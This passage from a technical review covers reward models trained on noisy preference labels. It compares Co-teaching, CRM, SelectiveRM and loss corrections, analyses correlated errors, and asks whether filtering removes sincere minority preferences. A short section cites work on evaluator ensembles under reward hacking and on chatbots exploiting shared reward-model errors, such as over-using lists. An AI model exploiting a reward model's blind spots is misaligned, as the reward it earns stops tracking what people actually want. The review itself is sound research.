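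The benchmark, RewardBench, is a bigger problem. At 40% noise, CRM did better than standard training in two of its four categories, ordinary chat (85.2% vs. 81.4%) and reasoning (86.2% vs. 72.5%), and worse in difficult chat (34.9% vs. 44.1%) and safety (68.9% vs. 71.2%). The standard model's reasoning score also rose as more labels were flipped, from 63.6% to 70.3% to 72.5%, so this category is a poor measure of how well a model learned from HH-RLHF.

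The overall RewardBench score gives reasoning much more weight than the other categories. Giving the four categories equal weight reduces CRM's lead and brings it close to its lead on held-out HH-RLHF pairs:

| CRM's lead over standard training, in points | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall score | 11.1 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| RewardBench, equal weights | 5.0 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
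| Held-out HH-RLHF pairs | 4.3 | 4.0 | 1.1 |

On the held-out pairs at 40% noise, CRM raised accuracy only from 60.0% to 61.1%. Wrong labels in the test pairs hide part of the true gain. If a quarter of those labels are wrong at random, each point of true improvement raises measured accuracy by only half a point, so CRM's true gain is about 2.3 points, still far below 9.9.

Zhang and colleagues' results on Skywork-Reward, a more carefully filtered dataset, are better evidence that CRM handles wrong labels. On RewardBench, CRM beat standard training by 2.3 points with no added label flips, 9.4 points with 20% flipped and 8.8 points with 40% flipped. With equal weights, the leads were 1.8, 6.5 and 5.3 points. When the original labels were good, CRM helped little until the researchers added errors.

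CRM was also slightly better than the standard model at detecting wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues trained both models with 40% of the labels flipped, then looked at the 40% of pairs with the highest loss under each model. Of these pairs, 83% had flipped labels for CRM and 78% for the standard model. The standard model still had a high loss on most of the flipped labels after training on all of them for two epochs, so it hadn't memorised them. This agrees with Afsharrad and colleagues' finding that large reward models barely fit random labels in short training runs. Peer selection is supposed to protect against memorisation, so a second network is less useful when little memorisation occurs.

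At 40% noise, CRM did best when it dropped 30% of pairs (74.4%) and worse when it dropped 40% (69.8%). On handwritten digits, by contrast, Co-teaching had improved when it dropped a larger share of examples than the noise rate. The difference may arise because many correctly labelled preference pairs contain responses that are hard to tell apart, and a strict filter removes these pairs along with the errors.

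### CRM against loss corrections

Zhang and colleagues compared CRM with cDPO, rDPO and ROPO, the losses designed to tolerate wrong labels without finding them. They adapted all three to train reward models. Averaged over the three training datasets and their tests, accuracy in per cent was:

| Training method | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| cDPO | 69.9 | 61.9 |
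| rDPO | 70.0 | 62.3 |
| ROPO | 69.7 | 57.7 |
| CRM | 74.2 | 68.2 |

At 40% noise, all three corrections did worse than standard training. This conflicts with *ROPO*, whose method beat ordinary DPO by several points at the same noise rate, so these losses may work less well outside the setting they were designed for. The averages also probably contain at least one mistake, because the standard model's RewardBench scores for UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped are identical in every category to its scores for HH-RLHF with none flipped.

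On other benchmarks, CRM's advantage over the loss corrections was much smaller. The next table gives results after training on HH-RLHF, with the best of the three corrections chosen separately for each row:

| Benchmark | Flipped | Standard | Best correction | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMB, helpfulness | 20% | 66.1 | 68.4 (rDPO) | 68.4 |
| RMB, harmlessness | 20% | 61.6 | 68.1 (rDPO) | 65.1 |
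| RM-Bench | 20% | 58.0 | 62.3 (rDPO) | 63.1 |
| RMB, helpfulness | 40% | 60.6 | 64.0 (ROPO) | 64.7 |
| RMB, harmlessness | 40% | 60.5 | 63.8 (cDPO) | 64.0 |
| RM-Bench | 40% | 55.9 | 54.1 (rDPO) | 57.2 |

At 20% noise, which is closer to the estimates for human labels, rDPO did about as well as CRM while using only a single model. At 40%, a different correction did best on each benchmark. A developer wouldn't know in advance which one to use, so CRM's consistency has some value even though its lead is small.

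The comparison was also close on HelpSteer3, which has human labels and no added flips. CRM scored 74.7% on RewardBench, against 71.3% for ROPO and 68.6% for standard training. It led the best correction by about a point on RM-Bench and RMB helpfulness, but trailed rDPO by 2.2 points on RMB harmlessness.

### What CRM costs

Compared with training one three-billion-weight Qwen model normally, training two with CRM took 2.6 times the computation, twice the memory and 2.2 times as long. Training a single seven-billion-weight Qwen model took 2.3 times the computation and memory and 2.4 times as long. With similar resources, CRM scored 77.2% on RewardBench and the larger model scored 73.0%. CRM also needs fewer resources during reinforcement learning, because developers keep only the better of the two small models. But this comparison uses the overall RewardBench score, which exaggerated CRM's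 advantage on HH-RLHF.

The two models don't have to be the same. A three-billion-parameter Llama paired with a Qwen of the same size scored 78.8%, slightly more than two Llamas (77.6%) or two Qwens (77.2%), possibly because models with different designs make less similar mistakes. The highest score, though, came from two seven-billion-parameter Qwens (86.2%).

### Peer selection with DPO

CRM also works without separate reward models. In the DPO version, two language models select preference pairs for each other, using margins computed from the probabilities that DPO already uses as scores.

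Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the trained models' responses with reference answers on 300 prompts. Counting a tie as half a win, the win rates in per cent were:

| Task | Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | DPO | 86.0 | 83.5 | 78.5 |
| Helpfulness | CRM | 88.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 |
| Harmlessness | DPO | 71.0 | 69.5 | 76.0 |
| Harmlessness | CRM | 78.5 | 78.0 | 77.0 |
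| Reddit summaries | DPO | 68.5 | 56.0 | 46.5 |
| Reddit summaries | CRM | 67.5 | 64.5 | 61.0 |

On summaries, CRM had no advantage without added flips but led by 14.5 points with 40% of labels flipped. Its lead on helpfulness also grew as noise increased. Both results fit the idea that CRM removes wrong labels. The harmlessness results don't fit, partly because DPO's score rose at 40% noise, where GPT-4 judged 30% of the comparisons to be ties.

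CRM averaged 76.3% across all nine results, and rDPO, the best of the other methods, averaged 71.6%. In direct comparisons on MT-Bench with 20% of labels flipped, CRM beat rDPO in 34% of cases and lost in 30%, with the rest tied. With 40% flipped, it won 59% and lost 30%. With DPO, peer selection therefore performs about as well as the best loss correction at moderate noise and clearly better at severe noise.

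### Plain Co-teaching against optimal transport

Co-teaching had a less favourable result in the optimal-transport study by Pan and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for their method, SelectiveRM. They trained reward models on single responses labelled good or bad, not on preference pairs, and flipped 20% of the labels.

SelectiveRM assumes that similar responses should have similar labels. It converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then matches each recorded label with one of the model's predictions. The cost of a match is

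squared distance between the two responses + loss of the prediction on the label

Suppose ten responses are nearly identical refusals, nine labelled safe and one labelled unsafe, and the model gives each a 90% chance of being safe. Matching a "safe" label with any of these predictions carries a penalty of about 0.11, while matching the "unsafe" label carries a penalty of about 2.30. The "unsafe" label would fit the prediction for a harmful response better, but harmful responses are far from the refusals in meaning, so that match also carries a high penalty.

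SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of the labels and leaves out those with the highest transport cost, whereas ordinary optimal transport has to match every label. With κ at 0.9, it would drop the odd label in this example. SelectiveRM then trains the model on the matched labels and repeats the matching with the updated predictions. Pan and colleagues set κ to 1 minus the noise rate that Cleanlab estimates.

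The models' R² scores on the true labels were:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| F-correction | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
| Co-teaching | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| Robust DivideMix | 0.263 | 0.451 | 0.731 |
| ILDE, the best rival | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Co-teaching improved on ordinary training by only 0.02 to 0.03 and did about as well as F-correction, which needs only one network. Robust DivideMix, a later version of DivideMix, did much better, so the weak result doesn't apply to every method derived from two-network training.

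Selecting labels wasn't the problem either, because most of SelectiveRM's advantage comes from leaving labels out, which Co-teaching also does in a different way. A version of SelectiveRM that dropped poor matches but ignored the similarity between responses reached 0.279, 0.450 and 0.751. A version that considered similarity but matched every label reached 0.259, 0.413 and 0.710.

Co-teaching may have had little to improve in this set-up. Pan and colleagues trained only a small three-layer network on top of a fixed language model, and stopped when validation results hadn't improved for 30 epochs. Both choices limit memorisation even in ordinary training. In Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's experiment on photographs, stopping ordinary training at its best point also removed Decoupling's advantage.

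The two language-model studies also conflict less than their headline figures suggest. In Pan and colleagues' study, co-teaching reduced average squared error by 3% to 8%. On held-out HH-RLHF pairs with 20% of labels flipped, CRM reduced the share of wrong predictions by 12%, partly because of its ordering. The studies used different measures, but both found a modest gain on data like the training set.

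SelectiveRM's effect on finished language models was also small. On HarmBench, a Qwen model's safety score rose from 0.727 with the ordinary reward model to 0.745 with SelectiveRM, and a Llama 2 model's rose from 0.953 to 0.965. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail if label errors follow a consistent pattern, because similar responses would then have similar wrong labels.

### Co-teaching+ and JoCoR

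No published work appears to test Co-teaching+ or JoCoR on preference pairs. The comparisons by Huang et al., Zhang et al. and Pan et al. include neither method, so the two sides of the dispute over whether to keep two networks different or make them agree have yet to be compared on this kind of data.

TREND gives its models different data orders to keep them from becoming alike, while CRM gives both models the same order to keep them at a similar level. Neither adds a filter or a penalty based on how far the models' predictions differ, and the two methods have never been run on the same task.

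## When do both networks keep a wrong label or reject a right one?

If two reward models both favour the worse response in a pair, both will keep a flipped label for that pair and reject a correct one, and exchanging their selections won't help. They can also reject the label of an annotator who sincerely prefers a response that most people don't.

### What a second model adds

Suppose 30% of labels are flipped at random, and two reward models each predict the better response in 70% of pairs. Neither model has memorised any labels yet, so their predictions don't depend on which labels are flipped. A simple filter keeps a label only if it matches a model's prediction, which is the same as keeping it only if its loss is below 0.69.

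With one model, the filter keeps the correct labels where the model is right (0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all labels) and the flipped labels where the model is wrong (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%). It therefore keeps 58% of the labels, and 84% of those (49/58) are correct.

A stricter filter keeps a label only if it matches both models. Its success depends on how often the models are right or wrong together. If each has an error rate e, and the correlation between their errors is ρ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), then

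both wrong = e² + ρe(1 − e)

both right = (1 − e)² + ρe(1 − e)

With e at 0.3 and unrelated errors, both models are right on 49% of pairs and wrong on 9%. The filter keeps 0.7 × 49% = 34.3% of the labels as correct ones and 0.3 × 9% = 2.7% as flipped ones, so 93% of what it keeps is correct. With a correlation of 0.5, both models are right on 59.5% of pairs and wrong on 19.5%, and precision falls to 88%. Out of 10,000 labels, the filters keep:

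| Filter | Correct labels kept | Flipped labels kept | Share of data kept | Label precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 4,900 | 900 | 58% | 84% |
| Two models, unrelated errors | 3,430 | 270 | 37% | 93% |
| Two models, error correlation 0.5 | 4,165 | 585 | 47.5% | 88% |
| Two models, identical errors | 4,900 | 900 | 58% | 84% |

The stricter filter resembles the last stage of Robust Collaborative Learning, which keeps an example only if all the peers select it. Co-teaching requires only one model to select a label, so its precision in this example is 84% however correlated the two models' errors are. The correlation does affect whether the errors persist. Of the flipped labels that A passes to B, B also favours the wrong response on 30% if the models' errors are unrelated, 65% if the correlation is 0.5, and all of them if the errors are identical. When B favours the right response,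 its loss on the flipped label is high, so it is less likely to pass the label back.

Adding a second model raises precision but discards a lot of data. By the earlier sample-size rule, the second model adds nothing, because the labels that two models with unrelated errors keep are worth about 2,700 clean ones, compared with about 2,760 for the labels that one model keeps.

However, the rule assumes that the remaining errors are random, which they aren't after this kind of filtering. Where a model favours the wrong response, correct labels contradict it and flipped labels match it, so the filter keeps only the flipped ones and raises the noise rate on those pairs from 30% to 100%. With one model, this happens on 30% of pairs. With two, it happens only where both are wrong, which is 9% of pairs if their errors are unrelated and 19.5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. A second model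 helps mainly by reducing the number of these pairs, and correlated errors remove much of that benefit.

A single model can match the precision of two less accurate models and keep more labels. A model that is right on 80% of pairs would keep 62% of the labels with 90% precision. Two models that are each right on 70% of pairs would reach the same precision if their error correlation were 0.2, but they would keep only 41% of the labels.

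### Where the two models disagree

When the two models predict different winners for a preference pair, the label must match exactly one of them, so a match with one model is no evidence that the label is correct. In this example, models with unrelated errors would disagree on 42% of pairs. Because the flips are random, 70% of the labels on those pairs are correct, the same as in the whole dataset. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, they disagree on only 21% of pairs, but 70% of the labels on those pairs are still correct.

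Among these disagreements, each model in Co-teaching+ favours labels that match its own prediction. This doesn't help if the models are equally accurate. If their errors are unrelated, only model A is right on 21% of pairs, and only model B is right on another 21%. The labels that match A's predictions are the correct ones in the first group (14.7% of all labels) and the flipped ones in the second (6.3%), so 70% of them are correct, the same share as among all the disagreements.

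If A is right on 80% of pairs and B on 60%, then 86% of the labels that match A are correct, compared with 47% of those that match B. After the exchange, A would train on the less accurate labels, even though it is the better model. Losses also depend on a model's confidence, so a model that is usually right when confident could do somewhat better than these figures suggest.

Disagreement between the networks is more informative when they sort photographs into ten classes than when they label preference pairs. Suppose 30% of labels are flipped, each equally likely to name any of the nine wrong classes, and one network is right while the other predicts a wrong class. A flipped label then matches the mistaken network only one time in nine, so 95% of the labels that match either network are correct (0.7/(0.7 + 0.3/9)). Methods designed for photographs can use this information, which preference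 pairs don't provide.

### Why reward models make the same mistakes

Unlike the image networks in the original experiments, two reward models often start from the same pretrained language model, so almost all their weights are identical when training begins.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared how ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma scored different answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma models did, and words about relationships lower. One developer had trained a model of each kind on the same preference data. The Llama version gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variations of "Love".

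The underlying language models had the same leanings before any reward training. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both families with the same data and settings, the difference was hard to remove. The study used one-word answers, which differ greatly from ordinary preference pairs, so it doesn't show how often these leanings lead to a wrong choice. But two reward models built on Llama would share them, and changing the random seed or the order of the data wouldn't remove them.

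Biased labels can also lead models with different origins to the same mistake. Suppose annotators like long answers so much that 60% of labels are wrong on pairs where the shorter answer is better. Both models learn the bias, so the filter keeps the wrong labels on those pairs and drops the right ones. The same would happen if annotators shared a preference for confident answers.

Networks can make the same mistake even when no obvious pattern in the labels explains it. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained a chatbot against five reward models, each built on a separately pretrained language model. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. After reinforcement learning with three of the individual reward models, and with the average of all five, about half of the chatbot's answers were lists. The researchers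 suggest that the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way to answers unlike those in the training data.

Comparing models can't reveal a mistake they all share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this by showing that the same scores are consistent with different true qualities. Suppose two models both give a long answer 3 points and a short one 1 point. The long answer might be better by 2 points, or the answers might be equally good and both models might be adding 2 points for length. The models agree in both cases, so only outside evidence, such as trusted labels, can distinguish them.

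Afrin and Shihab also show that if a single judge's scores are used as the true quality, the judge's random errors look like an error that all the models share. Using two judges solves this problem if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the models' errors. Such judges may be hard to find for open-ended prompts. When Afrin and Shihab used two judge models from different families, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

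### How correlated are the errors?

Papers rarely report how often two reward models make errors on the same preference pairs, but the correlation between their errors can be estimated from how often the models agree. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seed, then made five reward models from each. When choosing between two responses, reward models from the same pretrained version agreed 86% to 90% of the time, depending on the task and model size, compared with 78% to 81% for those from different versions.

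The individual models were right on about 66% to 71% of human-labelled pairs. Two models that are each right 70% of the time would disagree on 42% of pairs if their errors were unrelated. The correlation between their errors is therefore 1 − d/0.42, where d is the share of pairs on which they actually disagree. Agreement rates of 86% and 81% imply correlations of 0.67 and 0.55. In the example with 30% flips, these correlations would give a label precision of 86% to 87%, compared with 84% for one model.

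These correlations are probably too high. The agreement and accuracy figures come from different sets of responses, and a wrong test label makes both models look wrong. If the models' true accuracy were 80%, the correlations would be 0.56 and 0.41.

Afrin and Shihab measured errors in scores instead of errors in choices. Averaging four reward models reduced the error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones. The usual formula for the effective number of models is

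n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

so the average correlation was about 0.55. This may also be too high, because the researchers used another model's scores as the true quality.

The most detailed measurements are for AI judges, which are language models that compare responses by following instructions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, report these average error correlations:

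| Judges compared | Error correlation |
|---|---|
| A leading commercial model and a small open one | 0.07 |
| Ten judges, from five small open models with two prompts each | 0.21 |
| Two training runs of a Qwen model with different seeds | 0.36–0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 |

The two Qwen runs are the closest match to the two-network methods, and their correlation would give a precision of about 89% in the example. The three commercial models show that using different companies' models doesn't guarantee different mistakes. On RewardBench, they chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, they averaged 71% accuracy with an error correlation of 0.60. Their majority vote was right only 68% of the time, slightly worse than a typical one of them alone.

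The effect of sharing a base model is less consistent in these tests. Hossain and colleagues expected judges from the same model family to make more similar errors than judges from different families. Errors within a family were more similar by 0.19 on UltraFeedback, but less similar by 0.08 on RewardBench. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more similar errors among models with the same developer or architecture, and among more accurate models. On one of its datasets, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. A preference pair has only two responses, so two models that are both wrong always choose the same one.

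The correlation between two reward models with the same origin is probably well above zero but well below one, so a second model should catch some errors that the first one misses, but fewer than one would expect from the 93% figure. Combining models of different origins and abilities may help, judging by CRM's results with a Llama and a Qwen and by the low correlation between commercial and small open judges. But a weaker model also makes more errors of its own, so the least similar partner isn't necessarily the best one.

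### Correct labels that both models reject

The stricter filter also rejects many correct labels. If the two networks' errors are unrelated, then out of 10,000 labels it removes 2,730 of the 3,000 flipped ones and 3,570 of the 7,000 correct ones.

The models reject hard pairs most often, and both often reject the same ones. This isn't always harmful, since many of the pairs with unstable losses in CRM's early experiments were ambiguous to people too. But a pair can also be hard because the better answer contains a subtle point the models haven't learned yet, and dropping that pair removes a label that could have taught it to them.

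Rare topics have a similar problem. Suppose two models with unrelated errors are right on 90% of pairs about common topics and 55% of pairs about a rare one, with 30% of labels flipped in both groups. The stricter filter keeps 57% of the common labels and only 27% of the rare ones. A rare topic that made up 5% of the dataset would make up about 2.5% of the selected data. About 22% of its remaining labels would be wrong, compared with 0.5% for the common topics. The models then have fewer and less accurate labels to learn the rare topic from, so they may continue to reject its correct labels.

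### Sincere minority views

Suppose nobody makes a mistake, but 70% of people prefer response A and 30% prefer B. The dataset contains many similar pairs, each labelled by one person. Under a reward model that has learned this split, labels for A have a loss of 0.36 and labels for B have a loss of 1.20, so small-loss selection drops the labels for B first.

If selection drops half of the labels for B, the remaining labels favour A by 70 to 15. A's share rises from 70% to 82%, and the ideal margin rises from ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 to ln(0.7/0.15) = 1.54. If selection drops all the labels for B, no finite margin fits the remaining labels. The process can also reinforce itself, because once the model has learned the 82% share, its loss on a label for B is 1.73, which makes the next round of selection even more likely to drop that label.

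Reinforcement learning then magnifies the change. If the starting model is equally likely to produce either response and the penalty weight β is 0.5, the ideal policy trained with all the labels produces A about 5 times as often as B. With the filtered labels, it produces A about 22 times as often, so it rarely produces B even though three in ten people prefer it.

The same filtering would be almost exactly right if enough of the dissenting labels were errors. If 20% of labels were flipped at random, a recorded split of 70 to 30 would mean that about 83% of people actually preferred A, and the ideal margin would be 1.61. With only one label per pair, neither the losses nor the models' agreement can distinguish such errors from real disagreement.

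Both models learn what most people prefer, so both have a high loss on a minority label, even if their mistakes are unrelated. Making the second model more different from the first therefore doesn't keep them from both rejecting it. They reject minority labels more reliably as they get better at predicting the majority preference.

### How much disagreement is sincere?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels in MultiPref, which has four per pair, and HelpSteer2, where three to five people rated each response. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless every preference was slight. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred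 the other.

The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded what might have caused the disagreement. A pair could have several causes, and the most important were:

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
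| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

For example, one request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One response described the database in the first person, and the other imitated its command line. Both are reasonable readings of the request, so preferring either response is not clearly a mistake. The disagreements in the row for errors in a response are the closest to ordinary label noise, because some annotators may have missed an error that others saw.

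Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator error. Their evidence is suggestive, but they inferred the causes from the texts. Two answers can differ in length even if length didn't affect anyone's choice, and an inattentive annotator can also make mistakes on questions of taste. The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa of about 0.59.

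One study found that standard reward models don't recognise divisive pairs. It tested whether a small difference between the two responses' scores could distinguish pairs with strong disagreement from pairs with high agreement. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, even when they were trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. They often favoured one response as clearly on divisive pairs as on pairs where people agreed, so a sincere minority label can have as high a loss as a flipped label on an easy pair.

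AI judges had the same weakness. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 74% of diverging pairs and 73% of high-agreement pairs. The CRM study suggests that developers estimate noise by having a stronger AI model relabel a sample. That model would probably pick one side on many divisive pairs, and the developer would count labels for the other side as errors. The estimated noise rate would then be too high, and the filter would drop more minority labels.

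### Modelling the disagreement

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to output a mean and a variance for each response, so it predicts a range of opinions as well as a single score. The difference between two responses' scores then follows a bell-shaped curve. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and one above 1.5 as a strong preference. The same limits apply to negative differences, which favor the other response.

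Suppose response A's mean is 1 point higher than B's. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 84% of people prefer A, 16% call a tie and almost nobody prefers B. If the standard deviation is 2, about 60% prefer A, 17% call a tie and 23% prefer B. An ordinary reward model would need a smaller margin to represent the second case, so the two responses would look similar. The extra output lets the model distinguish a pair that few people have a preference about from one they disagree about.

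The results were better than with standard models but still modest:

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detecting divisive pairs, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detecting divisive pairs, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-variance method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
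| Predicted distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The earlier method is a form of distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023. It learns only from which response each annotator preferred. Those choices give little information about variance, because a mean difference of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 predicts the same choices as a difference of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The new method also uses ties and the strength of each preference, and it accounts for annotators judging similar responses alike. It learned about disagreement and still predicted which response people preferred as accurately as the standard model did.

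*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise labels can't reveal how people's preferences for different responses are related, whereas asking people to choose the best of three can. Suppose A and B are short answers, C is a long one, and people split 50 to 50 on every pair. If people's opinions of the three answers are unrelated, a third of people favour each one. But if half the people like short answers and the other half like long ones, 50% favour C, and 25% each favour A and B. The pairwise results are the same in both cases, so a developer who wants to know whether disagreement comes from distinct groups with different tastes needs more than pairwise labels.

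### The case for filtering and the case for modelling

The first reason to filter labels is that some are mistakes. In an example from the CleanRM study by Pan and colleagues, a user asks to reschedule something for 10 AM. One response uses that time and the other changes it to 2 PM. Anyone who prefers the second response has probably misread it, so dropping that label does a reward model little harm. Keeping such labels shrinks the margins on easy pairs. Filtering also works with datasets that have one label per pair, and a reward model trained on the filtered data gives the single score that reinforcement learning normally uses.

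A second example in the same study, which is harder to defend, compares a response that offers practical help with one that offers empathy and reassurance. Pan and colleagues say that both are appropriate and that neither quality always matters more. They nevertheless suppose that the practical response is the true preference, so people who choose the empathetic one add noise. They define noise as the probability that a label differs from a single true answer, so a pair on which people split 70 to 30 has 30% noise even if everyone answered sincerely and carefully.

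This definition also limits what the theory behind SelectiveRM guarantees. Pan and colleagues prove an upper bound on the model's true error for the examples the method keeps, and they argue that leaving out noisy labels tightens the bound. But the bound doesn't cover the examples the method drops. If those include most of a minority's choices, the model can satisfy the bound while serving that minority badly.

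Modelling disagreement is most justified when both choices are reasonable. A developer who knows that a request is divisive can have the chatbot ask what the user wants, offer both kinds of answer or follow a consistent policy. A reward model trained on filtered labels pushes the chatbot towards the majority's answer and hides that there was a choice to make. Keeping the original labels doesn't fully solve this, because a standard reward model still gives each response only one score.

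Modelling disagreement also has drawbacks. It works best with several labels per pair, or at least with labels that record ties and strength of preference. It doesn't separate differences in taste from carelessness, since inattentive annotators can make an uncontroversial response look divisive. The chatbot still has to give some answer, so the developer must decide whose preference to follow. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest removing divisive pairs in some cases, but their method marks the pair as divisive without treating either side's labels as wrong.

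A developer could combine the two approaches by filtering labels on questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a response used the right time, and keeping the dissent on questions of style or values. For a sample of the remaining pairs, they could then ask the dissenting annotators to judge again without seeing their first answers. If all the dissent on a 70–30 pair came from random slips, those annotators would choose the minority response again only about 30% of the time, whereas most would repeat their choice if they sincerely preferred it. A repeated choice could still come from a bias, such as a preference for long answers, but it would be strong evidence that the original label wasn't a slip.

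## How well do the experiments test these methods?

Most experiments on two-network training follow the same plan. Researchers take a dataset with trusted labels, change a chosen percentage of them at random, give the method that percentage as an input, and measure accuracy on clean test data. They know which labels they changed, so they can also calculate label precision. But a developer wouldn't know what percentage of the labels are wrong, and random changes are probably easier to detect than people's mistakes.

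### When the noise rate is wrong

Han and colleagues gave Co-teaching the true noise rate in their main tests, but they also tried wrong values of τ on MNIST. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Noise | τ at half the true rate | Three quarters | Correct | 1.25 times | 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 94.9 | 96.3 | 97.3 | 98.9 | 99.4 |
| 50% symmetric | 75.9 | 82.0 | 91.3 | 98.6 | 79.4 |
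| 45% pair | 66.7 | 77.9 | 87.6 | 97.9 | 69.5 |

At 50% symmetric noise, halving τ lowered Co-teaching's accuracy by 15 points, to below that of Decoupling (81.2%), which doesn't use a noise rate. With the correct τ, Co-teaching beat the single-network MentorNet by only 1.3 points, so in this test a good estimate of the noise rate mattered far more than the exchange between networks.

Estimates for preference data can easily be this far off. The agreement figures for HH-RLHF are consistent with any error rate from 25% to 37%. A developer who assumes 25% when the true rate is 37% sets τ to about two thirds of the true rate, and the reverse mistake sets it to about 1.5 times the true rate.

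On the digits, a moderate overestimate was safer than an underestimate. CRM's results on preference pairs at 40% noise pointed the other way.

A single label-error rate can also be wrong for every part of a dataset. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* sorts telescope detections into false alarms and real changes in the sky, such as supernovae. The astronomers added artificial supernovae to the images and labelled these as real. They labelled all other detections as false alarms, although a few were real. They then moved some artificial supernovae into the false-alarm class, until 15%, 25% or 35% of the labels in that class were wrong.

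They compared plain Co-teaching with a version that selects low-loss examples separately within each class and drops almost nothing from the clean one. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Wrong labels added to the false-alarm class | Share of all labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | Class-by-class version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91.2 | 92.0 | 92.2 |
| 15% | 7.5% | 86.6 | 89.9 | 88.3 |
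| 25% | 12.5% | 84.9 | 89.4 | 89.1 |
| 35% | 17.6% | 81.2 | 83.1 | 87.1 |

The class-by-class version was clearly better only at the highest noise level, and the reason may be the share of examples each method was set to drop. The astronomers had plain Co-teaching drop 16%, 26% and 36% of all examples, about twice the overall share of wrong labels. At the highest noise level, at least about half of the labels it dropped must therefore have been correct. The class-by-class version dropped only about 18% of examples at that level. The smaller differences in the table could also be chance, because the 4,820 test detections came from just 306 objects and the paper gives no error bars.

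Errors in preference data could be concentrated in one kind of pair, such as those where the shorter answer is better. A single τ would then remove too few labels from those pairs and too many from the others, and a developer usually doesn't know which pairs need the higher rate.

### Help from clean labels

Wei and colleagues chose JoCoR's λ, the weight on agreement, by trying values from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 on a clean validation set. They ran the rival methods with default settings. They suggest using small-loss selection to pick out a clean subset when the validation labels are noisy. That subset would consist mostly of examples that are already easy for a network, so a λ that fails on hard examples could still score well.

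The Clothing1M validation set contained 14,000 images with checked labels. A developer with 14,000 checked preference pairs could also train on them, or give them to a method such as CleanRM that learns from trusted labels. A fair comparison would let every method use the same checked labels.

The choice of epoch also depends on clean labels, and it affects the comparison. On Clothing1M, JoCoR beat ordinary training by 5.1 points at the end of training but by 3.1 points when each method was measured at its best epoch, so about two fifths of the final lead came from training the ordinary network for too long. Reward models are trained only briefly, so the best-epoch comparison is probably closer to their situation.

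### Artificial flips and human errors

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, built a test with real human errors, called CIFAR-N. They paid crowdworkers to relabel the training images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and treated the original labels as the truth. Three workers labelled each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, for a base rate of three cents per ten images. The researchers rejected only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern, and didn't use the original labels to screen anyone.

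Individual workers' labels were wrong for 17% to 18% of the images, and the majority vote of three workers was wrong for 9%. CIFAR-100 has many similar classes, and with one label per image, 40% of its labels were wrong. Workers mostly confused classes that look alike, such as trucks and cars, or one animal and another. They also favoured some classes over others, such as "automobile" over "truck". Statistical tests showed that the chance of an error depended on the image as well as on its class.

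Each image has three labels. If every worker had the same chance of error on every image, at least one of the three would be wrong on 44% of images. The actual figure was 40%, so errors were moderately concentrated on some images.

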